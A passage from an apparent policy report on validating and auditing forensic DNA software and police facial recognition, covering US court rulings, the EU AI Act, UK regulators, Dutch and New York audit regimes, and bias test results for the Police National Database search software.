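Their account of the standard's purpose is also partly an interpretation. They take the idea that laboratories should set boundaries on use largely from an AAFS factsheet, but the *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* states that such factsheets do not interpret the standards they summarise.

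Two of the five researchers, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify about this kind of software. Krane was the defence's expert in *Ortiz* and Adams was one of two defence experts in *Anderson*, two cases discussed below. This gives them a stake in the argument, though readers can check their claims against the published reports.

STRmix's own developers also found that analysts miscount the contributors to DNA mixtures. In their published study of samples from 31 laboratories, analysts underestimated the number for 64% of five-person mixtures and for every six-person mixture, and never overestimated it. New York's figure of 25 out of 40, or 63%, is therefore typical.

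### What compliance is worth in court

In 2019, police in Pennsylvania found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identity card. The state laboratory could not say whether DNA on the gun was his, so police sent the data to Cybergenetics, which reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson asked the court to exclude the result.

When deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, federal judges weigh factors including error rates, peer review and whether standards govern the technique. Perlin, co-founder of the company behind TrueAllele, produced a document explaining, paragraph by paragraph, how the system complied with ASB 018. In *United States v. Anderson*, Brann (2023) accepted this explanation and counted it in favour of admitting the evidence.

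The judge's treatment of one paragraph shows how little such a document may need to contain. The standard requires a laboratory to check its settings on data other than those it used to choose them. Cybergenetics wrote that it did "sufficient testing" on "a variety of data sets" before releasing new software. The judge held that this seemed to satisfy the requirement because Anderson had not refuted it. The passage he quoted did not include the number of samples the company had tested or the results.

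The federal appeal court for the region upheld the decision in March 2026. Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, wrote that disagreements about compliance were a matter for cross-examination at trial. But Anderson had no trial because he had pleaded guilty while keeping his right to appeal. Most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, so a dispute that judges leave for cross-examination may never reach it.

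Compliance was only part of the case for TrueAllele. The government cited 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, though Perlin had helped write seven of those eight. Cybergenetics had also run the data through five programs made by others and got similar ratios. Agreement between programs is useful evidence, but it would not reveal a wrong assumption that the analyst had entered into all of them.

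The court also cited Perlin's estimate that the chance of a false match was about one in 146 trillion. No test could be large enough to count errors that rare. The estimate comes from a calculation that leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as swapping two samples, which are far more common.

The court decided *United States v. Ortiz* on a narrower question, whether the laboratory had tested the STRmix software on samples like the one in the case. In January 2020, San Diego police stopped a car carrying Francisco Ortiz and three other people, and found a gun. The police laboratory assumed that five people had left DNA on it. STRmix calculated that the DNA results were 542 million times more likely if Ortiz was one of them than if he was not.

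The laboratory had tested STRmix on mixtures of up to five people, and according to its manual, mixtures of six or more were unsuitable. But at several places on the genome, the chart showed 12 peaks, which would mean at least six people. The analyst thought two of the peaks were artefacts of the machine, while Krane thought they were real.

Two of the other people in the car were a mother and daughter. Nobody had told the analyst, who had assumed that the unknown contributors were unrelated. If both women had touched the gun, their shared variants would have hidden at least one peak at each place, making six contributors likely even if the analyst was right about the artefacts. The laboratory had also used up some of an already small sample by running it several times, which made faint peaks more likely to disappear.

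Prosecutors argued that miscounting the contributors would only make the software more cautious. The developers' study gave some support for this, since undercounting tended to exclude people who had contributed. But when analysts assumed too few contributors in San Diego's tests, the software wrongly included people, with ratios of up to 539. Those ratios are far below 542 million, but none of the studies measured the effect of a wrong count on six-person mixtures. The judge also pointed out that the laboratory refused to analyse such mixtures, which would make no sense if the count hardly mattered. He excluded the result in June 2024 (*United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*, FindLaw).

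Relatives also mattered in *United States v. Johnston*, a New York case about DNA on a comforter that six members of one family had used. In March 2025 a federal judge excluded the DNA evidence because of gaps in the laboratory's capabilities and because the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), adds that the judge also found the evidence irrelevant, since nobody disputed that the people in question had left DNA on their own comforter. The government appealed, and The Legal Aid Society (2025) and two lawyers' associations filed a brief supporting Johnston.

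These rulings are compatible with *Anderson*, because a judge can accept that a program is reliable in general and still find that a laboratory used it on the wrong kind of sample. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, noted in 2024 that poor validation can make DNA evidence unreliable and cited *Ortiz* as an example, according to Hall Approved's *United States v. Jazzmon Russell*.

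Ortiz's lawyers could argue that the sample was out of range only because San Diego had set a written range. If its manual had only told analysts to "exhibit caution" with complex mixtures, as Colorado's report did after finding several false negatives, the government could have said that the analyst had been cautious. Clear limits make a laboratory's results easier to challenge, so laboratories have a reason to avoid setting them unless a standard requires it.

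### Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies product certification to police software. It bans some uses and lists others as "high-risk". Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. *Recital 59* explains that police systems are included because an inaccurate or badly designed one may single people out unjustly, which can lead to surveillance or arrest.

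Makers assess most of these police systems themselves. *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*, a guide by the Belgian law firm Timelex, notes that biometric systems are the one exception. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the maker of a facial recognition system may assess it alone only if it fully applies the relevant EU technical standards. If those standards do not exist, or the maker departs from them, an outside assessor must examine the system. For systems meant for the police, that assessor is a public authority, normally the national data protection authority, whose certificate lasts up to four years.

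The European Commission has published examples of systems on and off the high-risk list. Combined with Article 43, they give this picture:

| Police system | High-risk? | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective facial recognition | Yes | The maker if it fully applies EU standards, otherwise a public authority |
| Live facial recognition in public places | Banned, with narrow exceptions that are high-risk | The same |
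| Score for whether a detained suspect will reoffend | Yes | The maker |
| Software that judges whether a witness is credible | Yes | The maker |
| Forecasts of where burglaries will happen | No | Nobody, under these rules |
| Gunshot detection | No | Nobody, under these rules |
| Number-plate readers | No | Nobody, under these rules |

The Commission reasons that gunshot detectors respond to sounds and plate readers respond to vehicles, so neither assesses a person. This reading fits the wording of the Act, but it leaves out systems that send armed officers to a street where they may stop whoever is there. The Commission acknowledges that police could later use plate data to reconstruct someone's travels.

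DNA mixture software is not among the examples. It might fall under the high-risk list's entry for software that evaluates the reliability of evidence. The Commission says that a program matching marks on bullets only searches a database for similarities and does not evaluate reliability. A maker of DNA software could make a similar argument, although a likelihood ratio goes further than a search result because it measures the strength of the evidence.

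For systems on the list, the maker has to manage risks, document the design, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The system must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A maker that assesses its own system has as much freedom to decide what is appropriate as a laboratory has to decide whether its studies were "sufficient". Technical standards could define the required accuracy more precisely, and a police force could ask for the maker's test results before buying. Timelex advises forces to consider whether they can trust the maker's assessment, since the forces will face the consequences if it is wrong.

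Self-assessment has practical advantages. The maker already has the code and the data, and few authorities have the staff to examine every product. Authorities can also investigate a system after it goes on sale, but that check may come only after someone has been wrongly arrested.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment came into force that postponed them for police systems to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Act's original bans, including the ban on predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, have applied since February 2025.

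### The statutory code in England and Wales

England and Wales regulate the forensic work more than the software. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave an existing regulator legal powers. The regulator's Code of Practice, which Parliament had to approve, came into force in October 2023.

The code requires laboratories to define success before they begin testing. A laboratory first sets out what the users of its results need, then assesses the risks and writes acceptance criteria. It then runs the tests and compares the results with those criteria. This prevents a laboratory from finding, for example, a false negative rate of 16% and only then deciding whether that rate is acceptable.

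The code also requires outside accreditation for many activities, including DNA analysis. Assessors from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service visit regularly and can suspend or withdraw it. ASB 018 leaves approval to the laboratory's own technical leader, but American laboratories face outside checks under other rules. In an earlier case that Brann cites, an FBI audit had confirmed that Michigan's state police laboratory followed the guidelines for this kind of software.

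The regulator can investigate work that puts the course of justice at substantial risk, and can order a laboratory to stop the work until it fixes the problem. But breaching the code is not a crime in itself and does not automatically exclude the evidence. Experts have to declare whether they complied, and courts may take a failure to comply into account.

The code is the stronger model for DNA software, because someone other than the laboratory can find that it has failed. However, the code covers only the forensic activities that the regulator has defined, so a police force that buys software to score people for risk needs no accreditation under it. The acceptance criteria also matter, because an accredited laboratory can set criteria that are too easy to meet.

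### Writing a standard that a system can fail

A useful test of any requirement is to ask what result would break it. Several of ASB 018's requirements have no clear answer, but more definite wording could supply one. The numbers here are only illustrations:

| Wording in ASB 018 | Wording that a laboratory could fail |
|---|---|
| "Address" sensitivity and specificity | No more than 1 in 1,000 comparisons with people who did not contribute may give a ratio above 1,000 |
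| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test at least 300 different mixtures for each number of contributors |
| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Report error rates using the analysts' own estimates |
| Demonstrate "potential limitations" | List the types of sample that the laboratory will refuse |
| Decide whether a software change needs a check | Rerun a fixed set of samples on every new version and explain any change in the results |

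Limits should cover every feature that can make the software fail. For DNA, these include the number of contributors, the amount of DNA, how damaged it is and whether relatives may be present. For a face search, they would include the size of the face in the picture and the length of the watchlist. An officer or analyst should be able to tell from the list whether a case is inside the limits, without judging whether it "seems complex".

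The error rate that a laboratory wants to claim determines the minimum number of tests. As with face matching, claiming a rate below 1% requires about 300 independent tests without an error. A laboratory can easily compare one mixture with thousands of people who did not contribute to it, but those comparisons are not independent because they all use the same mixture, so the laboratory also needs to test many different mixtures.

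Version control means that the certificate, the test report and the case file all list the same version. SWGDAM, a group of forensic scientists that advises the FBI, recommends this in its draft *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*. The draft also recommends choosing data that challenge the software and including samples that may be unsuitable for it. These are good rules, but the draft mostly uses "should", which SWGDAM reserves for good practice, so a laboratory could ignore them without breaking a requirement.

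Laboratories can reasonably object that detailed rules will not suit all of them. A small laboratory that never accepts mixtures of more than three people should not have to make hundreds of five-person samples. Jin and colleagues answer that a standard can let each laboratory choose its own range and pass mark, as long as it must state them. A laboratory could choose a very low pass mark, but a defence lawyer could tell the court about it.

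Retesting is necessary even when the software stays the same, because the people and equipment around it change. A laboratory that hires new analysts could test them each year on DNA mixtures with a known number of contributors and check how often they count correctly. If they start to miscount four-person mixtures as often as New York's analysts miscounted five-person ones, the laboratory should lower its limit to three contributors until they improve.

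## Choosing the auditor, its access and its powers

Essex Police itself commissioned both studies that tested its facial recognition cameras, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The force acted on the bad results in one of them, but it also decided what to tell the public and left the worst figure out of its summary.

An audit regime takes some of these decisions away from the police. Whoever sets one up, usually a legislature, has to decide:

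- who appoints and pays the auditor, since one that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient
- who chooses the systems to examine, since a police force could leave out the ones it is worried about
- what the auditor may see, since written policies show what officers should do but not what they actually do
- what the auditor judges a system against, since software can comply with privacy law and still pick out the wrong people
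- whether the auditor must publish its findings
- what the auditor can order when the findings are bad.

Four existing regimes differ widely in who the auditor is, what it can access and what powers it has. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK. The Netherlands Court of Audit audits the Dutch government's spending and operations. New York City has the POST Act, which covers police surveillance technology, and Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to choose staff. Local Law 144 does not concern policing, but researchers have studied its effects more closely than those of any other law that requires audits of algorithms.

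| | ICO audits of police | Netherlands Court of Audit | POST Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits, and who pays | A regulator, funded mainly by fees from organisations that handle personal data | An independent state body, funded from the national budget | An inspector general within the city government | A firm that the employer hires |
| Who decides what to examine | The ICO and the police force agree | The Court | The Act, as the police interpret it | In practice, the employer |
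| What the auditor sees | Documents, some records, interviews and demonstrations | Whatever it needs from the government | Police records, by subpoena if necessary | Data from the employer or the software's maker |
| What it judges against | Data protection law | Its own published framework | The Act and the police's own policies | Nothing: it calculates selection rates, with no pass mark |
| What the public sees | A summary | A full report | A full report | A summary on the employer's website |
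| What happens after bad findings | The force may reject the advice, but the ICO can use separate powers to issue orders and fines | The Court reports to parliament | The police must reply | Nothing, under this law |

### Audits by consent in the UK

The ICO can audit a police force with the force's consent, or compel it to cooperate by issuing an assessment notice. It chose consent for its audits of police facial recognition, which began with two Welsh forces. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) explains that the regulator and the forces agreed what the audit would cover. The auditors then read policies, interviewed staff, inspected some records and watched demonstrations of the software. They made 17 recommendations, which the forces could accept or reject.

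In a voluntary audit, staff who don't expect a penalty are more likely to show the auditor what goes wrong, and nobody spends months arguing about access. The force also knows that the ICO could issue an assessment notice if it refused.

But consent gives the force some influence over the scope and timing. In August 2025, ICO (2025) named London's Metropolitan Police among the forces it would audit next. That audit was delayed, and the ICO did not publish it, with its 29 recommendations, until November 2026. By then the ICO had published its general conclusions about police facial recognition, which did not cover the Met, the country's heaviest user of live cameras.

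Those conclusions, from August 2026, drew on audits of five forces. According to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO had made 107 recommendations and the forces had accepted all of them at least in part. Some concerned good practice rather than legal duties, so not every recommendation indicates a breach. A force that accepted a recommendation "in part" could have rejected its most demanding elements.

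The Welsh audit accounts for only 17 of the 107 recommendations, which leaves an average of 30 for each of the other three forces. (If the ICO counted the joint recommendations once for each Welsh force, the average is about 24.) The lower Welsh figure isn't good evidence that the Welsh forces are better run, because the ICO tailors each audit to the force and warns readers not to compare the reports. Tailoring makes the advice more useful to the force, but the public can't use the audits to tell which forces are doing badly.

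Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that Emily Keaney, the ICO's deputy commissioner, said "significant improvements are still needed" at the five forces. Compliance was better for live facial recognition than for searches of stored photographs. Compliance may be worse at other forces, because the ICO started with early adopters and Keaney noted that more forces are now introducing live cameras with no experience of using them in public.

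### Why "reasonable assurance" is not a finding of accuracy

The ICO rates each area it audits as giving high, reasonable, limited or very limited assurance that a force's procedures comply with data protection law.

A good audit rating does not show that the software works. The ICO acknowledged in 2025 that its audits look at governance "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology", and nobody can measure an error rate by reading policies and watching a demonstration. The rating is easy to mistake for a finding on accuracy because, as the ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) notes, the law requires accuracy, including appropriate steps to find and remove bias.

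The ICO audited Essex Police, for example, in November 2025, when the force's camera vans had been out of use since late August. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that Essex had already paused its deployments over possible problems with accuracy and bias. The ICO nevertheless rated the force's live facial recognition "reasonable", as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports.

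The rating makes sense because the ICO was assessing how Essex handled the risks. Essex had passed them up to its senior boards, which were monitoring them, as a well-run force should. A force can therefore earn a good rating for how it handles a bad test result even if the software remains unfit for use.

An overall rating can also hide individual failures. In the Welsh audit, searches of stored photographs were rated high overall, though only 64% of the individual ratings were high, while 30% were reasonable, 3% limited and 3% very limited. The published summary does not identify the procedures that did worst. It names some areas for improvement, mostly in record-keeping, but as Computer Weekly pointed out, it gives only the priority of the recommendations and the type of facial recognition they concern.

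The ICO also praised the Welsh forces for having trained staff review the software's matches, but this does not show that the staff catch its mistakes. In the University of Essex study in London, officers caught at most 16 of 30 known errors, and police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny.

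Another auditor, using different criteria, reached a very different verdict on South Wales Police. In *A Sociotechnical Audit*, Radiya-Dixit (2022), then at the University of Cambridge, scored police uses of facial recognition against a list of legal and ethical questions, and the force failed. It may have improved in the three years before the ICO's audit, but Radiya-Dixit also asked broader questions, such as whether the public had any say in the use of the technology.

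An academic auditor like this needs nobody's consent and can publish everything it finds. But it depends on published documents and freedom of information requests, so it may be unable to tell a force that did no testing from one that tested and did not disclose it.

### What nobody told the regulator

An auditor that doesn't know what to ask for can make little use of its legal powers. In late November 2025, the ICO learned that the facial recognition program police across the UK used to search the Police National Database, a national store of police records, had a history of bias. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, had commissioned the tests that measured this bias. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its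 regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

Less than four months before, the ICO had given two forces its top rating for searches of stored photographs. That audit may have covered other software, so the rating was not necessarily wrong. Still, the ICO was auditing this use of facial recognition and did not know about a serious problem with the main national system.

One remedy would be to require the police and the Home Office by law to send the auditor every test result, including bad ones, within a fixed time, so that the auditor would not have to guess which tests exist. The auditor should also be able to order new tests. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved towards this by letting the ICO require an organisation to pay for a report from an approved expert. The ICO could use that power to have such an expert measure how often a force's own cameras miss people or pick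 out the wrong ones.

The ICO issues orders when it has clear evidence of a breach. In August 2026 it served an enforcement notice on the Metropolitan Police, partly because an officer had given an alleged stalker documents containing the victim's new address (Police Professional, *ICO orders MPS to improve data protection after serious disclosure breaches*, 2026). The force received another notice in October over privacy failings linked to Auror, an outside platform (Muncaster, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*, 2026).

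Both cases involved mishandled personal information, which is easier to prove than an unacceptable error rate. The ICO would need measurements of the software's error rate before it could order a force to stop using it for inaccuracy, and its consensual audits don't produce them.

### The planned British watchdog

On 4 November 2026 the UK government announced a planned independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, along with a requirement for independent tests for bias. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

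A watchdog that has to go to court has less power than one that can issue an order itself, because the police could keep using the system until a judge decided. But a court hearing also lets the police challenge the evidence, which matters if an auditor has relied on a small or badly designed test. A law could combine the two by letting the watchdog suspend a system for a few weeks and requiring a court's approval for anything longer.

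The new body would take over the work of existing overseers. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises the body powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, one of the existing overseers, welcomed the plan but asked whether the body would have enough money and expertise. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he says that oversight must include powers to audit and inspect, and that the government has not yet given enough detail about them.

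The ICO will keep its own responsibility for personal data, so it worries that two regulators could give a police force contradictory instructions. It also points out that regulators usually can't enforce a code of practice directly and have to rely on the law behind it. If Parliament puts the accuracy requirements only in a code, the watchdog may struggle to get its injunction.

The watchdog's independence from the Home Office will also matter. The Home Office is paying to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, and it has described the program it chose for searching stored photographs as "without bias". If it also appoints the watchdog's head and sets its budget, the watchdog will depend on a department already committed to the technology. Parliament could reduce that dependence by approving the appointment and fixing the budget for several years at a time.

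### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit is much more independent of the organisations it examines. Its board members hold office until they retire, the law gives it access to the government information it needs, and it chooses its own subjects.

In 2021 the Court published a framework for auditing algorithms. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and the security of the computer systems, with ethical questions considered in each area. The Court applied the framework in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) to algorithms ranging from simple rules for handling applications to more complex predictive models. One of the nine was the police's Crime Anticipation System.

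That system divides the country into squares 125 metres wide and forecasts where crimes such as burglary are most likely, so that commanders can decide where to send patrols. The police developed it themselves, so an auditor, unlike the defence with TrueAllele, didn't have to get past a private company's trade secrets.

Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police system was among the six that did not, and was one of three that fell short in several ways. For example, the police had not checked it for bias, which is an especially serious omission in software that learns from police records.

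Unlike the ICO, the Court judged every organisation against the same published requirements, so readers could see that the police were doing worse than some other agencies. The police also couldn't keep their system out of the audit by withholding consent. But the requirements mostly concern whether an organisation controls its algorithm properly. The Court found that the police had not checked for bias, but it did not measure how much bias there was or how many burglaries the forecasts had helped prevent.

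The Court reports to parliament, and ministers have to respond, but it can't order anyone to stop using an algorithm. The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, and in 2023 the national data protection authority began to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The audit added to the pressure for these changes, but probably less than the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

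Two years later, the Court's follow-up report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), counted 433 AI systems across 70 public organisations. Only 5% of the systems were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Regular follow-up audits are a useful substitute for the power to give orders because they show parliament whether anyone followed the advice, but they don't protect people from a bad system in the meantime.

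### New York's police-technology law

New York City passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act in 2020. It requires the city's police department, the NYPD, to publish a policy for each surveillance technology that describes what the technology does, how officers may use it and who can receive the data. The police must publish a draft policy and invite comments 90 days before they start using a new technology. An inspector general checks in a yearly audit whether the police follow their policies.

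The inspector general belongs to the city's Department of Investigation, which can subpoena records. Being part of that department gives the office some distance from the police, but not complete independence, because the mayor appoints both the department's head and the police commissioner.

The Act's main weakness is that the inspector general audits the police against policies they write themselves. A policy of using a tool "for legitimate law enforcement purposes" is almost impossible to break. The American DNA standard's call for "sufficient" studies has the same flaw.

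The inspector general's first review, *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), found that the police had grouped different technologies under single policies and repeated the same general wording across policies. The policies had too little detail for the full audit that the Act requires. The inspector general made 15 recommendations, and the police rejected most of them.

Grouping also let the police introduce new equipment without a new policy. When they brought back a robot dog called Digidog in 2023, they added it to an existing policy on cameras. The inspector general objected in a later review that a remote-controlled robot needed a policy of its own. A new policy would have required the 90-day wait and the invitation to comment.

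The city council tightened the law in 2025. The police must now publish a separate policy for each technology and say more about which outside agencies can get the data. They must also keep an up-to-date list of their surveillance technologies and give it to the Department of Investigation when it asks. Another new law requires regular audits of whether officers follow the facial recognition rules.

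The list may prove to be the most valuable change, because the inspector general previously had to learn about new tools from police announcements, contracts or the press. But the amendments did not let the inspector general reject a vague policy or suspend a technology. The police must respond to a recommendation within 90 days, and they can decline to follow it.

### New York's hiring-algorithm law

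Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to choose staff unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

The employer hires the auditor, who can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

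Impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and carry on using the tool without breaking it. (Other laws against discrimination still apply, which gives employers a reason not to publish such a figure.)

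In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues studied whether employers obeyed the law. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor or override a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that decides its software merely informs a recruiter has no duty to commission an audit or tell anyone about that decision. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that doesn't use such a tool from one that has decided the law doesn't apply or one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

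Employers could also withhold bad results. Auditors have told researchers that some clients paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The few published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to enforce it. The department had received two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place.

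The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might turn out to be lawful, but the difference suggests that the department missed most of the problems.

### What carries over to the police

The most important lesson is about which software the law covers. Police forces regularly say that a face match is only a lead and that an officer makes the decision. Under a definition like New York's, that policy alone could put face recognition outside the audit law, even where officers arrest people on little more than a match. A law for the police should cover any software whose output can contribute to a stop, a search, an arrest or a charge, whatever an officer is supposed to do in between.

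Such a broad definition would cover more tools than any auditor could examine thoroughly. The police could supply a full list, signed as complete by a senior officer, and the auditor could then choose a few systems to test in detail. The police should also have to list the tools they consider exempt and explain why, so that the auditor can tell an exempt tool from a hidden one.

Relying on complaints would work even worse for auditing police systems than for auditing employers' systems. A rejected job applicant at least knows that the application failed, but someone whom officers stop because of an alert may never learn that software was involved, as happened to most of the people arrested in the Miami cases. An auditor therefore has to pick cases from police records instead of waiting for the people affected to come forward.

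The impact ratio doesn't transfer well from hiring to live facial recognition. A fair hiring tool might be expected to select similar shares of each group of applicants. Live facial recognition should alert only on people on a watchlist, so unequal alert rates may come from the software, the choice of names on the list or who happens to walk past. An auditor has to measure error rates for each group and separately examine how the police compile the list.

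New York's rules sometimes let an employer rely on audit results pooled from several companies that use the same tool. That approach may not suit police forces, because pooled results for facial recognition could hide the poor performance of one force's cameras. The large gap between the two tests of the software used in Essex suggests that each force needs at least a small test on its own equipment.

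In other ways the police are easier to audit. The city has to watch thousands of employers under Local Law 144, many of which it knows nothing about, but has only one police department to audit under the POST Act. The police are also a public body, so a legislature can require them to open their records as a condition of buying the software, and can write the same condition into contracts with its makers.

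Fines, the main penalty in the hiring law, work poorly against the police. An employer pays a fine from its own profits, up to $500 for a first violation, but a police force pays from public money, so the cost falls on the residents the audit is meant to protect. Partly for this reason, the ICO has preferred reprimands to fines for public bodies since 2022. The power to suspend a system puts more pressure on the police force itself, which loses a tool it wants to use until it fixes the problem.

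## Acting on what a test or audit finds

A power to suspend a system is of little use unless people have agreed beforehand which results would justify suspension. Once a bad result arrives, the police have a reason to call it tolerable and their critics to call it unacceptable, so they can argue for months while officers keep using the software.

A force can settle much of this before the test by writing down what it will do about each result. For a face search system, the rules might look like this (the numbers are only illustrations):

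- If more than 1 in 100 searches for people who are not in the database return someone, the force raises the threshold within a week.
- If one ethnic group's rate is more than three times another's, officers may search only in cases of serious violence until the software passes a new test.
- If operators accept more than 1 in 20 planted wrong matches, the force suspends searches until it has retrained and retested them.
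- If the test is too small to show whether the system meets these limits, the force runs a larger one within three months.

Without the last rule, a force could treat an inconclusive test as a pass.

The rules should also name the person who has to act. A rule such as "The force will consider the findings" makes no one responsible for acting on them. The named person may sometimes have a good reason to depart from the rules, but should have to give the auditor that reason in writing.

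| Decision | When it makes sense | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the system | Testers know the cause of the problem | The new version has faults of its own |
| Restrict its use | The system works well enough in some conditions | Officers ignore the limits |
| Pause it | The problem is serious and nobody yet knows the cause | The force restarts without solving it |
| End it | The police cannot show that it works, or the harm outweighs the benefit | A similar tool returns under another name |

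After a fix, the testers should repeat the original test so that they can compare the results. They should also add new inputs, because a maker that has seen the old ones can tune its software to pass.

Britain's policing minister told Parliament in a written answer that face recognition algorithms bought with Home Office money must undergo independent tests for bias (Jones, 2026, *Police*). But a duty to test does not oblige anyone to act on the result, as the Police National Database shows.

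### What the database test found

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results, police search them about 25,000 times a month, using a program made by the German company Cognitec.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory tested that program. The laboratory used photographs of the same 401 recruits as in its tests of live systems, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The database included the recruit's own picture in 3,513 searches and did not include it in 3,914.

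With no threshold set, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.90 it still found the right person 91.9% of the time and never returned anyone wrongly. At lower thresholds, the number of false matches rose quickly, and much faster for some groups than for others:

| Group | False positive rate at 0.80 | At 0.75 | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
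| Everyone | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 33.8% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% | 20.0% | 44.5% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% | 15.2% | 36.9% |
| Aged 42 and over | 0.1% | 3.9% | 15.7% |

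At 0.80, the differences between men and women, between white people and the other two ethnic groups, and between people over and under 42 were all statistically significant.

At a setting of 0.80, the software's false match rate is 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, a hundredfold difference that critics often cite. But the white rate is so low that it seems to come from a single recruit, so the ratio could easily have been 30 or 300. At 0.70 the ratio is only about four, but the software returns the wrong person far more often for both groups. A force that compared the two settings by ratio alone would therefore choose 0.70, the worse one.

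The Home Office has not said which threshold police use, but it reports in its summary that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office gives no false positive rate for that setting in the summary, and states only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results.

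The real false positive rates could be quite different from those in the table. The test database held about 30,000 photographs from each of the six combinations of sex and ethnic group. If the police's database resembles the arrest figures the laboratory cites, about 69% of its photographs show white men and 1% show Black women. Face recognition software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and ethnic group, so white men have far more potential lookalikes in the real database than they had in the test. The gap between groups may therefore be smaller. But the real database holds 19 million photographs, so every group has more lookalikes and everyone's false positive rate is probably higher. To find out, the laboratory would have to repeat the test on a copy of the real database.

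### A month at the stricter setting

The Home Office had some warning, because it had tested an updated version of the database's search software in 2022 and found more false positives for women than for men. According to another answer titled *Police* (Jones, 2026), the Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October.

According to internal documents cited by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible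 match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 returned nobody at the new setting but would have returned somebody at the old one. Whether this was a loss depends on how many of those would have returned the right person.

Suppose the new threshold was 0.90 and that police images were as clear as the laboratory's. The software would then make almost no false matches and find 92% of the people who were in the database. If 14% of searches returned someone, the person was in the database in about 15% of them:

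0.14 ÷ 0.919 ≈ 0.15

The old setting could then have produced correct matches in only about 15% of searches, so nearly three quarters of the 56% that produced "leads" would have pointed only to the wrong people.

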